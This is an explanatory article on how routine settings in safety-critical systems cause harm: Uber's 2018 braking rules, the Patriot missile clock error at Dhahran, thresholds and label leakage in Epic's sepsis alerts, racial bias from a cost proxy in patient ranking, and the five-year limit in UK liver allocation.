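# Small technical decisions with life-or-death consequences in AI systems

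## What a minor technical decision is, and where AI systems contain them

AI systems rank hospital patients by risk, steer vehicles through traffic and answer questions from people in distress. Besides the parts that learn from data, each of these systems contains many values and rules that people chose, such as the score at which an alarm sounds, how long a vehicle waits before braking, and the quantity a model learns to predict. Most of these choices could have been different without anybody noticing, but a few have contributed to deaths, near misses or measurable harm to patients.

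A minor technical decision is a choice about how a system works that the people making it treat as routine. It takes little effort, changes few lines of code or configuration, and is not signed off by anyone senior. This definition depends on how people handled the choice at the time, not on its outcome, because after a death every contributing choice looks major. It leaves open whether small decisions tend to have small effects. Sign-off is the hardest part to check because public accounts of accidents often include the chosen value and the reason for it but not the name of whoever approved it.

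A minor technical decision produces a setting, which is a value or rule that people choose and the system follows. Thresholds, delays, defaults and orders of priority are all settings, whether they are in the program's code, a configuration file or a menu that a hospital administrator can open.

Settings matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Reactors, aircraft, ventilators and emergency call systems qualify under the broader definition in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which also covers harm to the environment. Safety engineers distinguish an accident from the hazard that comes before it. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions outside the system.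 A car moving at 45 mph with its emergency braking suppressed is in a hazardous state, and whether anyone dies depends on whether someone is in the road. A bad setting can therefore create hazards for years without causing an accident, and look like a good setting throughout that time.

### Bugs, model errors and the decision to deploy

Unlike a bug, which is code that does not do what its author intended, a setting usually does exactly what its author intended, and it causes trouble when the author intended the wrong thing or overlooked something. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, describes several accidents in which no component failed. One is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed spacecraft. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors on the landing legs.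 Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during descent, a known effect that nobody had written into the software requirements. The software was not supposed to be running at that stage, but the engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, which is a routine engineering decision. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

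ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses this class of risk. According to the National Academies, it covers cases where a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities, as well as misuse that designers could have foreseen.

Errors by a learned model are another separate case. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, such as images labelled "pedestrian". Nobody chooses for it to mistake a woman with a bicycle for a car, but people do choose how the rest of the system handles a label that is wrong or keeps changing. Developers expect their models to make some mistakes, and the settings around the model largely determine how much harm a mistake does.

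Deploying a system is usually a major decision. A hospital board that buys a warning system, or a company that sends test cars onto public roads, knows this and holds meetings about it, but the people in those meetings seldom discuss the configuration file.

There is some evidence of that neglect, mostly from practitioners' testimony. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues estimated in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine-learning code might be at most 5% of a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out of it. Lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, yet they observed that researchers and engineers may treat configuration as an afterthought and may not even see testing it as important. They also complained that programs tend to store parameters as bare numbers, with nothing to show whether a number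 is a decision threshold or something else. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) repeats the point about quality control and recommends that teams review changes to configuration as they review changes to code. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites later empirical work in which data, integration and operations, rather than modelling, dominate the effort of deployment.

None of these papers includes a count of injuries. The most dramatic loss that Sculley and colleagues mention is financial. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code started running again. Their paper supports the claim that settings get less scrutiny than code, but it doesn't measure how often people are hurt as a result.

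### From sensor to brake

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. It detects an object, classifies it, predicts where it will go, plans a path, and then acts. Uber's 2018 test vehicles are an unusually well-documented example because one struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, that March, and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the rules the car followed.

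Uber set the system's operating limits in advance. The system could engage only on routes the company had already mapped. Uber capped its speed at 45 mph and barred it from operating in heavy rain and snow, but allowed it to operate in the dark. The system detected objects using laser ranging (lidar), radar and cameras. Where these overlapped, it gave priority to some sensors over others and to recent observations over older ones.

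Developers rely on learned models most for classification. Uber's system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". Developers chose these categories and how the system would treat each one. The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history, which stored its past positions, and from a goal that it gave to most objects. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the system could project their path from their observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history.

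The car's planning and acting depended on numbers that its designers chose. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The first figure is about 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Local police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so Uber had set the limit below what the tyres could achieve. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the danger remained after that second, the system braked up to its limit, but only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

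The Volvo that Uber had modified also came with its own automatic emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, that feature switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to rank competing commands from two systems.

Many of these rules are sensible and easy for a competent engineer to defend. Some newer driving systems use a single trained network for several steps, replacing the hand-written rules in the middle of the chain. But people still choose the speed caps, the operating limits and the conditions for handing over to a human.

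### From patient record to clinician

Hospitals use prediction models in a similar chain of steps. Software reads a patient's records, a model turns them into a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the system sends an alert, and a clinician decides what to do.

A model that estimates how likely a patient on a ward is to deteriorate within the next few hours depends on several small technical decisions. Someone has to decide which records it uses, how old a blood test can be before it no longer counts, what the software enters when a test is missing, and how often it recalculates the estimate. The software often enters a normal value for a missing test, which amounts to assuming that an untested patient is well. Someone also has to define "deteriorate" using only events that appear in the records, because the model learns from those events.

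The next decision is the threshold, the score at which the system sends a message. A patient who scores 0.58 triggers a message to a nurse if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.6. Other settings determine who receives the message, whether it interrupts their work, and how long the system waits before sending another after someone dismisses it.

The model is one step in this process, and people choose the rules that apply before and after it. The main difference from driving is that a car can go from detection to braking without human action, while the hospital's process ends with a clinician who has other patients to see. Many of the hospital system's settings therefore do good or harm by affecting that clinician's attention.

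### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Neither chain can be traced from setting to outcome with exact arithmetic. An older military case can, though it involved no AI, only hand-written software on a computer of 1970s design. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a battery of American Patriot air-defence missiles at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

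The computer tracked a missile by predicting where the missile would appear next and processing radar returns only from that region, called the "range gate". The prediction needed the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second, so the program had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary because its digits repeat forever, like the digits of one third in decimal. The computer's registers held 24 bits, and the program cut off the remaining digits.

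Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or roughly one in a million. The rest is multiplication:

- error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- error after 100 hours: about 0.34 seconds

The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO calculated how far the range gate would drift from its target as the hours passed:

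| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target lay outside the gate. The last figure implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 mph that GAO gives in its text, the shift would be about 575 metres, still more than four times the distance at which the battery lost its target.

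Skeel noticed that the timing error in the table should have almost entirely cancelled, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses and both times would carry the same proportional error. For pulses one second apart, the remainder is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. Skeel's explanation is that programmers had later added a more accurate conversion routine to help the system cope with fast ballistic missiles, but had inserted it in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full accumulated error in the result. On this account, the cut to 24 bits was a setting that worked as intended, and the incomplete improvement was a bug that made it dangerous.

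The original choice was reasonable for the Patriot's intended use. The Army had designed the system for Europe, where it would shoot at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 mph and move to a new site after a few hours. Even if none of the error cancelled out, four hours of running would have shifted the calculated position of such an aircraft by about nine metres. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place and the targets flew more than twice as fast.

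The Army was also warned on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The drift grows in proportion to time, so a one-line calculation shows that the shift would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not make that calculation because they assumed nobody ran the system for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the battery took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

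The clock error explains why the battery never engaged the missile, but an accurate clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because the Patriot could have missed. The Army at first claimed that Patriots intercepted 80% of the Scuds they engaged in Saudi Arabia, then lowered the figure to 70%. An account of the failure from the University of Notre Dame quotes testimony to a later congressional investigation that the true rate could be below 10%, "perhaps even zero".

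### Kinds of decision

The half-finished improvement at Dhahran was an update, a change to one part of a working system that can alter how another part behaves. Six other kinds of decision recur in AI systems. A threshold is the score above which a system acts or raises an alarm. A prediction target is the quantity a model learns to predict, which may be only a proxy for what its users care about. Rules for memory and delay determine which past information a system keeps and how long it waits before acting on what it detects. A fallback rule determines what a system does when it can't continue normally, such as whether a driverless car stops in its lane or pulls over. Supervision settings determine how closely a person must watch an automated system and how soon it warns someone who has stopped watching. A training signal is the feedback that makes some of a model's outputs more likely than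 others, such as users' approval of a chatbot's answers.

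## Alarm thresholds: sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs of sepsis resemble those of many other illnesses. Hospitals have therefore adopted software that scores every patient's risk many times a day, and somebody at each hospital has to decide which score sets off an alarm.

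### How a score becomes an alarm

At any threshold, a system will flag some patients with sepsis, miss others, and flag some patients who don't have it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and it depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model. Where sepsis is rare, even a good model mostly flags people who don't have it. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms.

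Researchers often summarise a model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers all possible thresholds at once, so it cannot show whether a hospital picked a sensible one.

The best threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be a patient's probability of sepsis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since it is wasted only if the patient doesn't have sepsis. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

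p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A hospital that considers a missed case of sepsis 19 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the predicted risk is above 1/20, or 5%. If it considers a miss 99 times as bad, it should act above 1%.

This rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of patients scored at 5% develop sepsis. Many scores aren't. For example, a score of 60 on the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, now sells does not mean a 60% risk (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). A hospital can still apply the rule to such a score if it first checks in its own records how often patients with each score developed sepsis.

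C_FN and C_FP are harder to estimate. C_FN is only the harm that an alarm would have prevented, which is close to zero if a doctor is already treating the patient. C_FP includes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and it grows if many false alarms lead staff to ignore true ones.

### A threshold of 6 at the University of Michigan

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, produced a score from 0 to 100, and Epic suggested an alarm threshold between 5 and 8. The operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

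In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model there by comparing its scores with the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis.

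Those counts give a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. For 1,000 patients, 70 of them with sepsis, the result looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

About one alarm in eight is correct. Picking 181 patients at random would find about 13 of the 70 sepsis cases, ten fewer than the model finds.

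The 47 misses are cases in which the model did not warn of sepsis. The study measured how well the model warned and did not trace any death to a missing alarm. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed.

An alarm is most useful for patients whose doctors have not yet acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset, but it missed roughly 680 others like them. It caught about a fifth of these patients and flagged 38 hospital stays for every one it caught.

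Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the threshold low and the configuration hypothetical. Epic argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward should have a higher one. The principle is sound, because a false alarm disrupts a dedicated team less than a nurse in the middle of other work. However, the threshold Epic called low was 6, which was within the company's own suggested range.

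Raising the threshold did not fix the model either. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) studied 60,507 adult admissions in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*. EHRIntelligence reported that at thresholds from 8 to 10, the model could have identified only 12.9% to 19.7% of patients far enough ahead of their clinicians to be useful. Between 14.8% and 21.5% of patients with confirmed sepsis never reached the threshold.

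Michigan's results were similar to those elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the original model across 922,754 patient records. The hospitals used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.

### What a lower threshold trades

An older model for emergency departments shows the cost of going lower, because researchers published its results at several thresholds. It used five measurements, including temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count, and its score was meant to be a probability. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) covers 15 months of use:

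| Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 76.4% | 5.8% | 9.64 |
| 0.040 | 79.0% | 5.2% | 11.16 |
| 0.036 | 80.1% | 4.9% | 12.03 |

Lowering the threshold caught another 3.7% of cases but added 2.4 false alarms a day. Because severe sepsis was rare in this department, at about 4 patients in 1,000, each additional case found came with roughly 80 additional false alarms. The average at the 0.050 threshold was only 16 false alarms per true one, so a hospital that looks at the average will underestimate how many false alarms the next reduction will add for each extra case it finds.

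If the score had been calibrated, patients scoring between 0.036 and 0.050 would have had a risk of around 4%, or about 23 false alarms per case. The real ratio in the same figures was higher, which suggests that the score overstated risk in that range. A hospital that put the raw score into the cost formula would have accepted several times more false alarms per case than it intended.

### Inputs that follow the doctor's suspicion

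Changing the threshold can't correct for a score that rises too late. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. The order then raises the score, and the doctor gets an alert about a patient they have just started to treat. In a test on old records, this counts as a correct prediction. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer the model is supposed to predict.

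Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the 2021 validation, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's training data set the onset of sepsis at the time when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came too late to be useful. They took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected it. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's performance three times, removing more of the late predictions each time:

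| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity at 6 | Positive predictive value at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians suspected sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Leakage may not have caused the whole decline, because the model also had less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

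Earlier and sparser data could therefore explain about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 decline between the last two rows, and leakage perhaps the other 0.06. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that removing the antibiotic orders would have made the test results more accurate without making the model useful.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with timing. The original model caught 14.7% of cases there, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

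Epic responded to Kamran's study by saying that other organisations had tested the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published evidence that it helped patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is a fair objection to judging an alert by its AUC alone, because a late alert might still speed up treatment if it reaches a different person, such as a pharmacist who can prepare the drugs.

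### The revised model

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported. Hospitals can train the new model on their own patients, and it uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. The results above are for the original model, but they still matter to many hospitals. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model.

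Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the two versions side by side on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With each threshold adjusted to catch 60% of cases, the new model's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

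The leakage problem also appears much smaller. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Dutta and colleagues got a more mixed result when they ran the model on 198,494 encounters at the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to clinicians. Excluding predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower its AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. The model's inputs still include medication staff have given, so a hospital can't assume the problem is gone.

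One exclusion makes the new results look better than they are. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was highest, nearly a third of patients with sepsis had no reliable score before sepsis began.

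The most important finding for anyone setting a threshold is how little the number means outside the hospital that produced it. To catch 60% of cases, the four health systems needed these scores:

| Health system | Threshold | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% |
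| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended starting with a threshold of 25 when first evaluating the model. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more at the other three sites. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases but also flagged 19% of patients without sepsis.

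Part of the variation comes from differences between hospitals' patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that copies another's threshold therefore can't know how well it will work until someone checks it against local records.

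### Repeat alerts and alarm fatigue

The revised model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, the median patient received 93 scores during a stay.

The wait between repeat alerts can change the workload more than the threshold does. The University of Michigan reported that clinicians using the original model there would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis if they checked each patient only at the first alert. Healthcare Innovation put the figure at 15, but the study's published counts are consistent with eight. If clinicians had responded to every alert to find sepsis that would develop within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case.

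A common remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated this rule and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false.

Silencing can also make alerts less accurate. Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised model, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. They checked its predictions hour by hour instead of taking each patient's highest score. On this measure, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC was 0.62. When they added an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53. They attribute this to false alerts early in a stay, which block alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. In the first two hours, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with at most 2.9% later.

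The study is a preprint. It simulated the silence after an alert while clinicians saw no alerts, so it can't account for a nurse who takes the first alert seriously and keeps watching. Still, it shows that the alert threshold and the length of the silence interact. A hospital that lowers its threshold to catch more patients will get more early alerts, and a long silence after those can suppress later alerts.

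Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, when most alarms prove false. Evidence for it in these sepsis studies is mostly indirect. Wong, Otles and colleagues inferred a large burden of fatigue from the number of alerts but did not measure how clinicians reacted to them. At one hospital that tracked responses, a team member told CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, that staff acted on about 50% to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes. He attributed part of the shortfall to staff turnover at a teaching hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of about 60% is a reasonable compromise between fatigue and useful warnings. The highest value in the four-system study of Epic's revised model was 26%.

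### Systems associated with fewer deaths

Other sepsis systems have stronger evidence that they help patients. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, in five hospitals. The study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after its introduction.

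Neither study assigned patients at random. The TREWS study compared patients who got a quick response with those who didn't, all in hospitals that used the system. Clinicians may respond faster when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. The COMPOSER study compared periods before and after the launch, so anything else that changed in those departments could have contributed. Both studies also tested the model, threshold, alert and staff response together, so the results can't be attributed to the threshold in particular.

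Epic's claim about mortality has similar limits. The company pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its original model with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, Healthcare Innovation reported. In a randomised trial of the original model, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent its warnings to both clinicians and pharmacists in one emergency department, and patients received antibiotics sooner. The result supports Epic's argument that a weak predictor can be useful if the right people receive the alert, but faster antibiotics do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure mortality in their study of the revised model.

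## Prediction targets and time limits in patient ranking

Epic's first sepsis model was trained to predict when a clinician would intervene, which was only a proxy for when sepsis began. Proxies are hard to avoid because hospital records contain no direct measure of how much care a patient needs or how much an operation would help.

A proxy can differ greatly from the quantity it stands for and still rank patients correctly. Suppose a hospital wants to rank patients by Z, but its model predicts Y. If Z is always 10 more than Y, ranking by Y gives the right order. The order can be wrong when the gap between Y and Z varies between patients. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because they compare predictions of Y with recorded values of Y. More data won't help either, because it improves the predictions of Y without changing the gap.

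### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to pick candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

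The software predicted costs well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients with the same score were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. If R is the score and H is a patient's health, a score without this bias would satisfy:

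E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

That equation roughly held with cost in place of H but failed for health, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. A patient who needs care and doesn't get it has low costs, and the software treated low costs as a sign of good health.

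The paper's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model can predict perfectly.

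A separate experiment shows what a new target can achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Prediction target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
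| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Cost was a defensible prediction target because one purpose of these programmes is to save money, insurers record costs for every patient, and sicker people cost more on average. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used products of this kind. But the programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care, so avoidable cost would have matched their purpose better.

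The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so patients who struggle to get care are probably sicker than their records suggest. But blood tests and blood pressure readings support the main finding. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. The study measured who would get extra help but did not count deaths or complications among the people left out.

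The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and again found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training method but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### The five-year limit in UK liver allocation

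A time limit can turn a good prediction target into a proxy. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the UK's organ donation body, began offering livers to named patients on a national list. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The national scheme covers donors who died after a brain injury, who supply about half of all donated livers, according to the charity British Liver Trust. Livers from people who died after their heart stopped go to the nearest centre, where doctors still choose the recipient.

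The designers considered three goals. They could give livers to the sickest patients, to those likely to live longest afterwards, or to those who would gain the most extra life. They chose the last, and the Transplant Benefit Score is their measure of it. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another predicts how long they would survive with this particular liver. The score is the difference:

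score = expected survival with the liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both terms count only the first five years, so no patient can score above about 1,826 days. Published scores are in days, which fits expected survival time within that period, although public explanations often describe the score as comparing a patient's chances of being alive after five years.

Two invented patients show what the limit does:

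| | Years alive within five, with the liver | Years alive within five, without it | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 30 |
| 62-year-old | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 12 |

Counting only the first five years, the 62-year-old gains 1.2 more years than the 30-year-old and gets the liver. Over a lifetime, the 30-year-old gains 18 more years than the 62-year-old. The order would reverse even if every prediction in the table were exactly right, because 28.9 of the 30 years the younger patient gains fall after the five-year cut-off.

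The lifetime order isn't always better, however. If the 30-year-old can safely wait for another liver and the 62-year-old can't, treating the older patient first saves both and gains up to 42 years instead of 30. The time limit is most harmful when an older patient outranks the younger one each time a liver becomes available, until the younger one is too ill for surgery.

The invented lifetime figures also exaggerate the typical contrast between younger and older patients. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* gives average survival gains of 4.9 years for recipients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. These averages also stop at a time limit, though a longer one, so they still omit some of the youngest recipients' gain. They suggest that a moderately longer limit would narrow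 the gap between younger and older adults without always putting the young first.

### Why the designers stopped at five years

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected to the five-year limit, warning that it underestimates what younger patients gain. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the warning and an explanation that the limit was chosen because five years of follow-up "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

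That reason is stronger than it sounds, at least for survival without a transplant. Most people receive a liver, die or otherwise leave the list within two years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper on updating the score, notes that few deaths were recorded after that point, so the estimates might be unreliable. Even the five-year figure relied on sparse data for its later years, and a 20-year figure would have been mostly extrapolation. Survival after a transplant is easier to track. People who received livers in 2006 could now have been followed for almost 20 years, so the argument about post-transplant survival has weakened since the designers made it.

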